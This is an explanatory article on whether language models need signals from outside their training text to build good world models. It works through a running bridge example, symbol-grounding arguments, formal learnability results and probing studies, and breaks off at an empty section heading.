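# Grounding in AI learning: whether good world models need signals from outside the training corpus

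## What grounding and world models are, and the argument in outline

Grounding, in artificial intelligence, is the connection between a system's internal states and the things those states are about. Researchers now debate it because of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained mostly on text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. These documents record what people wrote, so they record what happened only indirectly. Some researchers hold that a model trained this way inherits the mistakes and gaps in the documents, and that it needs some signal from outside them before it can understand the world well enough to act in it. Others reply that text already contains a good deal of information about the world's structure, or that the people who rate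 and correct a model's answers supply what is missing.

Suppose a developer trains a language model on every document about a town's new bridge across an estuary, including the engineers' calculations, the planning committee's minutes, inspection reports, press releases and angry letters to the local paper. The last document dates from the day before the bridge opened, so none of them records whether it stood. Given the first half of a new inspection report, the model can probably write a second half that an inspector would take for genuine. But an official might ask it whether the bridge will carry forty-tonne lorries in a gale, or what would happen if a crew took out one cable to repair it. If the engineers all copied the same wrong wind speed from the same handbook, every report relies on that number, and so would a thousand more reports of the same kind. The model's answer could then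 agree with all the documents and still be false. The model may have other text to draw on, such as old weather records, and how far such text helps is a large part of the dispute.

### World models

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, including what will follow from an action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small working models of their surroundings and test actions on these models before taking them. There is still no agreed definition, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory concedes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) before offering its own. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics research, collects several competing definitions. The chipmaker NVIDIA defines a world model as a system that learns how environments behave and generates videos of them.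 Other groups reserve the term for video generators that take an action as input, and still others focus on predicting a compact internal summary rather than the raw picture. According to the survey, the definitions all involve an internal representation of how an environment changes and what actions lead to.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a less demanding definition, under which a network has a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified picture of the current state of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases and deliberately leave out the effects of actions. They also do not infer a world model from accurate output alone, because a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, and it seems unhelpful to call the table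 a model of the game. Because definitions differ, two people can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it "has a world model". A network could meet Li and colleagues' definition for the present condition of the bridge and still wrongly predict what happens when a crew removes a cable.

Some notation makes the difference between predicting text and predicting events easier to see. A language model estimates

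p(next token | earlier tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A world model in the fuller sense estimates

P(next state | present state, action).

The Shanghai team place the second quantity in a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent cannot see the environment's full state. It acts, the state changes, and it receives a partial observation from which it must update its beliefs about the state. For the bridge, the state includes the loads and cracks in the steel, the action is removing a cable, and the observation is a gauge reading. The team add that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, which means that somebody sets a variable by acting rather than just observing its value.

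The two predictors can differ because a report about a bridge also depends on the inspector's habits, the template she fills in and the client who pays her. A text predictor has to account for these influences, while an event predictor can ignore them. The two can coincide when a document is a faithful log of actions and their results, because predicting its next line is then predicting the next event. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that the same kind of network can learn to predict either consequences or actions, depending on the order of the tokens and what the model conditions on. *From Word to World* (2025) applies this idea by training language models to predict the next state of text-based environments over many turns. The *Introduction* also warns that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting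 the effects of actions. Whether a network trained on next-token prediction learns to predict events therefore depends a great deal on what its data record.

### Who or what decides that an output is right

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and the source of the verdict changes from one stage to the next.

In pretraining the model works through an unlabelled corpus, a large collection with no added marks for what is true, good or correct. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to lower the loss

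L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

summed over all the tokens in the corpus. If the document continues with "safe" and the model gave "safe" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If the model gave it 0.1, the token adds about 2.30. The next token in the document is the sole judge.

Suppose that a hundred reports begin with identical words about the bridge, and that ninety continue with "safe" and ten with "unsafe". The average loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9. A model that gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of about 2.08, even if the bridge turned out to be unsafe. Real reports do not begin identically, and a model can use the differences between a careful inspector's prose and a careless one's, but it is still trained to match the frequency of words in context.

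The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model further on those answers, generally with the same loss as before. The demonstrator decides what is right, so if she trusts the handbook's wind speed, her answers will push the model towards it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people train the reward function, and its interaction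 with the model then runs automatically. Raters therefore judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model imitates their judgment for the rest. A rater judging an answer about the bridge normally has only the answer to look at.

Developers also use verifiable rewards, which a program computes without a person judging each case. The program may run code against unit tests, pass a proof to a proof checker, or compare an answer with a known one. These checks differ in what their results depend on. A proof checker's verdict depends on the rules of logic. Unit test results depend on what the code does when it runs, though a person chose the tests. Comparison with a known answer depends on whoever wrote that answer down. If the answer key lists "safe" because the engineers' report did, the program would consistently reward the engineers' error.

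An external signal is information about right and wrong from outside the pretraining corpus. Demonstrations, ratings, automatic checks, measurements and outcomes all provide such signals. A signal can come from outside the corpus even if the state of the bridge had no influence on it.

### Three senses of grounding

People use the word "grounding" for at least three different relations, and arguments about one of them slide easily into another.

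Grounding as reference means that a word or internal state stands for a thing in the world, not only for other words. When an inspector writes "the crack in the north tower", her words refer to a crack she could touch. In 1990, Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of whether a system that has only processed words can achieve this.

Grounding as information means that the training data would have been different if the world had been different. For example, a strain gauge bolted to a bridge deck gives a different reading when a heavier lorry crosses. Li and colleagues describe the general case using a world W, an observation function α that turns the world into data, and a network f that computes something from the data. If α yields the same documents for a sound bridge as for a bridge about to fall, then f yields the same output for both. More computing power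 or a better network design will not help, because the distinction was lost before training began.

Grounding as correction means that something checks the system's predictions or actions against what happens, and the system changes when they are wrong. For example, a program predicts that a bridge deck will sag 12 millimetres under a loaded lorry, a gauge measures 19, and the program lowers its estimate of the deck's stiffness.

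Any of these can be present without the others. A press release from the week before the opening has reference, at least for its readers, because its words are about the actual bridge. It may have almost no information about whether the bridge is sound, since the town would have issued the same text either way. An archive of honest inspection reports has both reference and information, but a model trained on it gets no correction from the bridge. Pretraining corrects the model many billions of times, but only against the next word. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, means roughly this when he claims that language models lack ground truth. A controller that learns by trial and error to damp the swaying of the deck has correction without using any words.

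The gauge's log is also an example of data that is grounded but unlabelled, since the bridge produced every reading but nobody has marked which ones are alarming. Labelled data can be ungrounded. For example, if a rater who has never seen the bridge prefers the more confident of two reports, the developer gets a label that the condition of the steel did not affect.

Published uses of the word mix these senses. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding as the mechanism by which symbols gain meaning, through consistent, causal values that depend on things outside the symbols. This definition concerns reference, but they also count human preference ratings as grounding, arguing that a system needs some outside source to tell good states from bad. Their main purpose is to separate grounding from embodiment, or physical presence. On their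 account, a program that acts on the internet and receives consistent feedback would have grounding but no body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also mixes senses in Patel's interview *Demis Hassabis*. He suggests that language may contain more grounding than linguists thought, that some enters through human raters, that correlating video with text is a proper form of it, and that there is an active form in which a system learns what its own actions do. These are four separate claims, and evidence for one would not establish the others.

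### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for a signal from outside the corpus runs as follows.

1. A corpus records what people said.
2. A learner fitted to the corpus reproduces the errors and gaps that its sources share.
3. A good world model must be right where the record has a gap or an error, including about the effects of actions.
4. So a good world model needs a signal that the world fixes.

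*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) draws the first premise as a diagram. One chain of arrows leads from human-authored content to tokens, then to a dataset, and then to a trained model. People consult the same content, but they also have an arrow labelled "experience" that runs directly to the world, and the model's route has no such arrow. The premise needs slightly different wording for video, because a camera records more than its owner meant to show, even though a person still chose where to point it.

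The second premise applies only to errors that the documents share. If one inspector misreads a dial and another misreads it the opposite way, the mistakes average out in a large enough collection. A systematic error, such as the wind speed in the handbook, remains however many documents the developer collects. The same point follows from the diagram. Floridi and colleagues count an output as a hallucination when a well-informed person could not have drawn it from reliable content. So if an output is false but not a hallucination, a well-informed person could have drawn the same falsehood from that content. Silver and Sutton (2025) give a historical example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. A system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics.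 They argue that people got past each stage by making hypotheses and running experiments.

The third premise is about generalisation, which is correct performance on cases that differ from those in the training data. The Shanghai team observe that the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a static corpus. A new bridge, for example, has no history of collapse to learn from. Predicting the effects of actions is a further difficulty. The bridges with few cables in the record might mostly be small footbridges, nearly all of which stand. That would be no reason to expect this bridge to stand after a crew removes some of its cables.

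Reference is not part of any of the four steps. Premises 1 and 2 are about information, and the conclusion is most naturally read as a claim that models need correction, though a corpus with better information, such as the gauge's log, might meet some of the same need. A model whose words refer correctly to the bridge could still be wrong about whether it will stand. Some philosophers would add a stronger first premise, that there is no model of the world without reference, but the argument as stated does not need it.

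It does leave open whether people can supply the signal. Silver and Sutton call a human verdict on an action a "prejudgement" if it is given before the action's consequences are known. An expert who reads a cake recipe and pronounces it good is prejudging. If someone eats the cake and reports that it was tasty, that report also comes from a human, but it measures a consequence, so Silver and Sutton count it as a grounded reward. Likewise, an engineer who approves the drawings of the bridge is prejudging, while a driver who felt the deck sway can report a consequence. Hassabis gives prejudgements more credit, because he thinks that raters who live in the world convey some information about it in their feedback.

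Silver and Sutton make the argument most forcefully, warning that without real-world data an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton goes further and denies that language models have world models, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, by drawing on content that people have already grounded. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as saying that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Ma and Narayanan agree only in part. They hold that understanding causes and learning from experience require grounding, but that prediction does not.

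On the other side, Sutskever told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The essay *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* makes a similar argument using a transcript in which a physics professor thinks in silence and then answers. The thinking leaves no trace in the text, but a good predictor still has to produce the answer. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) accepts that a model in training has only documents and no direct evidence of what their writers were thinking, but argues that it can still infer properties of the writers. Hassabis's view is somewhere between the two sides. He is surprised by how much these systems have gained from language alone, but expects they will also need planning and search. Patel, arguing with Sutton, grants that most of the computation will eventually go into learning from experience,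 but disputes that a model trained on text is the wrong place to start.

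## Whether words learned only from words can refer to things

Some philosophers hold that a system cannot have a model of the world unless its internal states refer to things in the world. Two thought experiments are meant to show that text alone cannot give a system this reference.

### The dictionary and the octopus

When Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, he had in mind programs that manipulated words and other symbols by explicit rules. He started from John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for exchanging Chinese characters so well that people outside take the exchange for a conversation. Searle asked whether anything in the room understood Chinese. Harnad asked a narrower question, whether the symbols could mean anything apart from how an outside reader interpreted them. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024)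 recounts that he called meaning that depends on a reader "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads.

His illustration was a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to other strings. The argument has three premises. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if something connects it to what it refers to. A definition connects a symbol only to more symbols. A program of this sort has only symbols and rules for combining them. If all three are true, any meaning in the program's output comes from the people who read it.

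A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "striped horse". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, accepts that a reader who has learned enough of the defining words by other means can learn the rest of the language from definitions. It treats the size of that starting vocabulary as a problem in graph theory. So the dictionary argument shows at most that some words need a connection to the world from outside language.

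Harnad thought the senses provided that connection. He wanted to tie symbols to two kinds of sensory representation, one that preserves the shape of what reaches the sense organs and one that keeps only the features that identify a category. He expected neural networks to learn both. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that the same problem arises for the sensory representations. If a system links the word "crack" to a stored image of a crack, we still need to explain what makes the image about the crack.

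Language models differ from the programs Harnad had in mind. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the symbols in those programs, but the model still learns them entirely from text.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It detects the signals and their order, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. Over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. When a message resembles earlier ones, the octopus can pass as the other castaway by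 imitating earlier replies. Bender and Koller argue that it would fail when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, since it has never perceived a coconut or anything else the castaway might use.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker is trying to get across. The octopus observes only the expressions. Bender and Koller add that a learner cannot reconstruct intents from expressions alone if it has no way to form and test guesses about those intents. On this account, the octopus does not learn meaning, and they predict that its use of language will eventually diverge from a person's.

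One can accept the conclusion about meaning but reject the prediction, roughly as Coelho Mollo and Millière do when they set up the problem. They observed in 2023 that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing. A plausible design might fail to throw a coconut, but so might one from a fellow castaway who had never built a catapult.

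### What a learner could get from assertions

The premise most open to doubt is that the expressions tell the octopus too little. Bender and Koller themselves discussed a possible exception, a learner that reads raw computer code and tries to work out what the code does when it runs. Programmers often include tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a line asserting that x equals 3. They expect their tests to pass, so the assertions are evidence about what the rest of the code means. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) investigated how much a learner could get from such evidence with unlimited data.

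They give the learner something better than a corpus, namely an oracle it can query as often as it likes. For any two expressions e and e′, and any surrounding text κ, the oracle returns

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner uses these results to build a representation of each expression. It emulates the language if a second program, without access to the oracle, can always determine from any two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The same learner has to succeed for a whole class of languages, because the language is not specified in advance.

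In a toy language of sums, written with digits and a plus sign, the expression "2+6" has the value 8 wherever it is a valid part of a longer sum. Merrill and colleagues call a language *strongly transparent* if every expression keeps a single value in all the contexts where it is valid, and they prove that a learner can emulate any such language. The learner lists all strings in a fixed order, shortest first. For "2+6", it queries the oracle about each string in turn until the oracle returns 1, meaning that the string and "2+6" have the same value. This first happens at "8", so the learner represents "2+6" by the position of "8" in the list. The search for "5+3" stops at the same place, and the search for "2+7" stops at "9". Every search ends because the list includes the expression itself, which the oracle would accept as a match. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have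 the same value.

Nothing in this procedure connects "8" to eight of anything. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is reference to real objects, a learner like this lacks it by definition. Their theorems concern Bender and Koller's further claim that such a learner could not even behave as though it understood.

Most languages are not strongly transparent. In ordinary code, for example, x may be 2 in one place and 5 in another. To show what can go wrong, Merrill and colleagues construct a class of very short programs that compare a visible number n with a hidden number M. The same construction works if M is a bridge's weight limit in tonnes and no document states it. Each context has the form "A lorry of n tonnes arrives", and the expression to interpret is "It is under the limit", which is true when n is less than M. The learner can choose any n and query whether the expression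 has the same value as "true" in that context.

Suppose the learner tries every whole number up to 1,000, and the oracle returns 1 every time. The limit could be 1,001 tonnes, or there could be no limit. The results are the same in both cases, so the learner must build the same representations. But when a lorry of 1,001 tonnes arrives, the sentence is false in one case and true in the other, so any verdict based on those representations will be wrong in one of them. More queries do not help, because the learner has to stop somewhere and the limit could be just above the heaviest lorry it tried. A learner given M in advance would not have this problem, and Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key.

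Real corpora provide poorer evidence than the oracle, because a model in pretraining cannot choose its questions and some documents contain false assertions, like the wrong wind speed in the engineers' handbook. If emulation is impossible even with a truthful oracle, it is also impossible with poorer evidence of the same kind. But the proof that transparent languages are learnable with the oracle gives little reason to expect the same from real text. English also has words like "that", whose reference can depend on what is in front of the speaker. The formal model leaves such cases out, because in it an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. Merrill and colleagues expect that including them would make learning harder, though they say they prove nothing about natural languages.

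But the theorem also counts a single error in one context as failure, however far-fetched the context. If no lorry weighs more than a million tonnes, the learner can find M in about twenty queries by repeatedly halving the range. The result is also a doubtful argument for contact with the world, because it concerns finite evidence for an unlimited range of cases, and observation is finite too. An engineer who only watched lorries cross could not rule out a limit just above the heaviest one she had seen. To do better, she would need another kind of evidence, such as a test of the steel.

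Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, replace perfection with probability. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends (not the hidden number above), U for her utterance and C for the context she shares with her listener. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about her meaning that remains after someone reads the utterance splits into two parts:

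H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and I(M; C | U) is the information the context adds to the utterance. Suppose a foreman sends the message "Take it down", and "it" is equally likely to be any of four cables. The crew can see which one he is pointing at, so they have no uncertainty. Anyone who has only the message has 2 bits of uncertainty and will pick the right cable at most a quarter of the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove a general limit of this kind for any method of reading the utterance, including the internal states of a perfect model trained on infinite text. They also report supporting experiments on artificial languages, omitted pronouns in Mandarin and descriptions of colours.

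The ceiling applies to people too, since a stranger who intercepted the foreman's message would do no better than the model. If an earlier message named the cable, a model that read both messages would have the missing information. How much this limits language models therefore depends on how much context people write down, which is probably a lot for an inspection report and very little for a shout across a building site. The result is also about identifying what someone meant on a particular occasion, and a reader who failed at that every time could still know what a cable is.

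### Meaning from relations and reference by inheritance

Researchers disagree about whether this is a serious obstacle. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

One reply to Harnad is that meaning does not consist mainly in reference. Piantadosi and Hill argue this in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, available only online, or bigger than a house. We would still call them stamps because they share a role: people pay for them and use them to send things. On this "conceptual role" theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, as force, mass and acceleration do partly through the equation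 f = ma. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered would therefore have acquired part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill add that the right relations are enough to determine what a word refers to. The theory is attractive for words like "justice" and "prime number" because nobody learns them by pointing at things.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a network of relations can be perfectly coherent and still fit more than one world. In a mirror image of the bridge's town, everything on our left would be on the right, and people would use "left" for what we call right. They would write exactly the same documents as we do. The relations among the words therefore can't settle which town the documents are about, so something else must. I find this objection hard to answer for a pure conceptual role theory, but the ambiguity doesn't make a predictor less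 accurate, because the two towns' documents continue identically.

 

Others doubt that language models have conceptual roles at all. Conceptual-role theories traditionally require a system to be sensitive to the inferences that connect concepts in thought, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, and a record of which words occur together may not be enough for that. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and denies that even a model's use of "and" has meaning. That is hard to defend, because "and" names nothing in the world and its meaning seems to consist entirely of the rules for its use.

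Another reply is that a speaker can refer to a thing by relying on other speakers' connection to it. Most people who mention the Andromeda galaxy have never knowingly seen it. Hilary Putnam's example was a speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still refers to elms, because other people in his community can tell them apart. Saul Kripke described names as passing along a chain of speakers that goes back to whoever first named the thing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that language models' words may refer in much the same way, since the models learn from text written by a community whose words already refer.

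If they are right, the octopus may have been referring to coconuts. Whether that is absurd depends on what it takes to join a chain of speakers. If a speaker must intend to use the word as others use it, the octopus probably does not qualify, because it may not realise that the signals are words. The octopus easily qualifies if it only has to produce the word because others produced it, but a parrot might also qualify by that standard.

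Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions that fall between these, taken from philosophical theories of how a state of a brain or a machine can be about something. The state must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the job of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first condition, so it carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. A strain gauge that sticks at zero is in error, because engineers put it there to track the load. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges can also be in error, because evolution selected them for that job.

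Text can satisfy the condition about information. A crack in the steel causes an inspector to write about it, her report enters the corpus, and training on the corpus changes the model's weights. It is less clear whether text can satisfy the condition about selection, because pretraining selects whatever helps predict the next token, and a state could help by tracking cracks or by tracking how inspectors write. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models meet both conditions, particularly those trained with RLHF. RLHF could help meet the selection condition because raters who prefer true answers would favour states that track the facts, at least where the raters know them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a later version of the argument, which still does not require direct causal contact with the world.

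Coelho Mollo and Millière propose a thought experiment to separate reference from sensory experience. In it, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but like a language model, it would still have only records that other beings produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that rich sensory data are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

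People who have been blind from birth give some idea of that difference. They learn what animals look like largely from language. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report that this knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions but diverges on colour. Xie and Alanwar see a parallel with language models, which in their view can recover the relations among concepts from text but must infer the perceptual content. The comparison is imperfect because a blind person has touched a dog and heard it bark.

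Ellie Pavlick replied in 2023 that thought experiments cannot settle the matter, and that researchers should instead examine models' internal representations to see whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Several groups have since looked for such structure in models' representations of colour, space and board games.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues hold that language models get around Harnad's problem by using content that people have already grounded, but they deny that inheriting this grounding solves the problem. In the final step of their diagram of how a model answers a question, the user interprets the model's output, a string of tokens, as a claim about the world. The model's apparent competence with meaning therefore comes from people.

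Floridi and colleagues agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that a model depends on a community whose words already refer, but they disagree about whether to call the result reference. The diagram can't settle this, because Floridi and colleagues build the user's interpretation into it from the start. Its missing arrow for experience doesn't settle it either, because a person who has only read about the Andromeda galaxy has no experience of it. A defender of inheritance can reasonably ask why reading is enough for that person but not for the model. Floridi and colleagues' best answer is probably that the person has experience of other things and can connect what she reads to it.

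Floridi and colleagues also make a more practical point about ambiguous questions. Two officials might both type "Is the bridge safe?", one thinking of pedestrians and the other of forty-tonne lorries. The model receives the same tokens from each, but "yes" may be warranted only for pedestrians. Their analysis shows that an answer is reliably sound only if it would be warranted in every situation that could have produced the prompt. The foreman's message has the same problem, and the remedy is to put more of the context into the prompt, whatever one thinks about reference.

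Ma and Narayanan hold that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They base this on a definition of intelligence as having goals and being able to predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They argue that goals and learning need values from outside the symbols, and that understanding causes requires acting in a consistent environment and receiving feedback. They concede that embodied systems will probably become intelligent first, because a consistent simulated world is hard to build.

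To show that prediction needs no grounding, they cite language models passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. This is good evidence about predicting text, but much weaker evidence about predicting what a bridge will do after a crew removes a cable, which by their own account requires interaction. Their argument relies mostly on feedback from an environment, so it supports a need for correction more than a need for reference. They also acknowledge that other definitions of intelligence could lead to other conclusions.

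### Reference and prediction

A system can predict well whether or not its symbols refer to anything. Suppose the bridge's gauges send their readings to a program as unlabeled columns of numbers. The program learns that column 7 jumps two seconds after column 3 passes 40, and its predictions are accurate for years. Harnad's remedy, the conceptual role theory and the conditions about causes and selection could each lead to a different answer about whether column 7 refers to the north cable for the program, but the predictions are equally accurate in every case.

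The results about information do limit prediction. If the foreman's message is the same for all four cables, a model that has only the message cannot reliably predict which cable will come down, even if every word in the message refers to exactly what the foreman had in mind.

Reference does not make a prediction accurate, either. The engineers who relied on the handbook were referring to the wind over the estuary, but they were wrong about its speed. They could be wrong about the wind only because their words referred to it. Even if language models refer to the world just as people do, a model trained on the engineers' reports would still have the wrong wind speed.

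## What models trained on text have learned about the world

Ordinary text clearly provides some grounding as information. If Lyon were north of Paris, train timetables, weather forecasts and many novels would be different. It is less clear how much of this structure a model learns by predicting the next token, since it could also predict well by learning which phrases tend to follow others. To find out, some researchers have looked inside networks for representations of a board, a map or a calendar. Others have tested models on tasks where the surface patterns of the training text don't help.

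### How a probe works

As a network reads a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, h, for every token. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact about the world from h. Suppose a language model reads ten thousand inspection reports, and we know the load on each bridge when the inspector wrote. The simplest kind of probe predicts the load y as

ŷ = w · h + b.

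Researchers choose w and b to fit, say, eight thousand of the reports, and test the probe on the other two thousand. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. A common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average load. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

A high score means that h contains information about the load, but training may not have put it there. A network with random weights also preserves some information from its input, so the score alone can overstate what training contributed. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, probed a network trained on taxi routes for the locations of Manhattan's intersections and got an R² of 0.988. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.53, presumably because nearby intersections appear in rides with similar starting points and destinations.

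The model may also not use the information a probe finds. For example, if every report began with a date, the network might carry the date through all its layers while predicting the inspector's verdict from other words. A probe would recover the date, but erasing it would not change the predicted verdict. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when a probe can decode several descriptions of the world from the same activity, it can't show which one the model relies on.

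To address this, researchers usually intervene on the network. They shift h in the direction the probe associates with a heavier load, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as it should for a heavier load. If it does, the network probably uses something like the load to make its predictions.

### Boards, colours and maps

The best-known early result of this kind involves Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, called Othello-GPT, on game transcripts that listed only the squares where the players moved. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but the moves it predicted were almost always legal, and probes of its internal activity could recover which squares were empty, black or white. When the researchers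 edited that activity to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could have produced that board.

The original probes had to be nonlinear. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked if they were trained to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. So a poor probe score may only mean that the researchers' labels don't match the way the network represents the board.

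Othello is a favourable case for learning from text, because the list of moves determines the board completely and every move obeys the rules. Ordinary writing has a much looser connection to what it describes. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only language models' representations of colour words with a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model can apparently learn that orange lies between red and yellow without seeing any of them, because how people see colours affects what they write about them. However, Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people make.

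In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could apply this sort of structure to a new setting. Their prompts drew a small grid world in text and showed what a few direction words, such as "left", meant there. The model then had to use related words, such as "right", that the prompt had not demonstrated. Small models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded. To check that it was not just repeating familiar phrases about grids, Patel and Pavlick rotated some worlds, which preserved the relations among the directions, and scrambled others, which destroyed them. GPT-3 did much better on the rotated worlds than on the scrambled ones, as one would expect if it relied on those relations. This result bears on the mirror-image town because a few examples were enough to settle which side was "left", though those examples were also text.

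Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures and works of art, from the internal activations of Llama 2 models processing their names. This is good evidence that text contains approximate information about locations and dates and that models learn it in training, but weaker evidence that they use the coordinates to answer questions about distance or travel.

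### How a network connects a word to a scene

These studies examined finished models. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead followed the connection between words and scenes as it formed during training. The researchers used transcripts of children talking with adults, which include notes on what was happening in the room. They gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so to an untrained network, "book" in a note was no more similar to a spoken "book" than to a spoken "horse".

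After training small networks on the transcripts, Wu and colleagues gave them prompts in which a note mentioned a book and the speech broke off after "I love this". They measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is −log p(book), and compared it with the surprisal when the note mentioned something else, such as a toy. For each word, the gain from the right note is the average of

[−log p(word | wrong note)] − [−log p(word | right note)].

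The gain grew throughout training. Early on, it was largest for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the corpus. Later, how often the tokens appeared together explained less and less of the variation in the gain, so the networks had learned something more general than which tokens occur together.

Wu and colleagues traced the effect to attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the note to the position just before the spoken word. Silencing them raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the probability of the right word. Silencing the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, showed almost no gain.

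In the text version of the experiment, the note is also just a token, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "symbol binding" is a natural description of it. Harnad could reply that the network has linked one dictionary entry to another. Wu and colleagues found a similar, somewhat smaller effect when they replaced the notes with photographs, but part of the input then no longer came from text.

### Reasons for failing a test

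A language model might give the wrong weight limit for a bridge because nobody ever wrote down the limit or anything from which a reader could work it out.

Or perhaps the limit can be worked out from a table of steel grades in one document and a drawing of the deck in another, but almost no document states it. The corpus then contains the necessary information, but next-token prediction provides little reward for combining it.

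A third possibility is that the test is unfair. The model might have the limit right but give it in tons when the marker expects tonnes, or it might lose track of a long question that has little to do with bridges.

A model's failure directly supports the argument for a signal from outside the corpus only when the cause is information missing from the corpus. Developers could address the other two problems by changing how the model is trained or tested, so it matters which of the three explains a given failure.

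### Taxi rides through Manhattan

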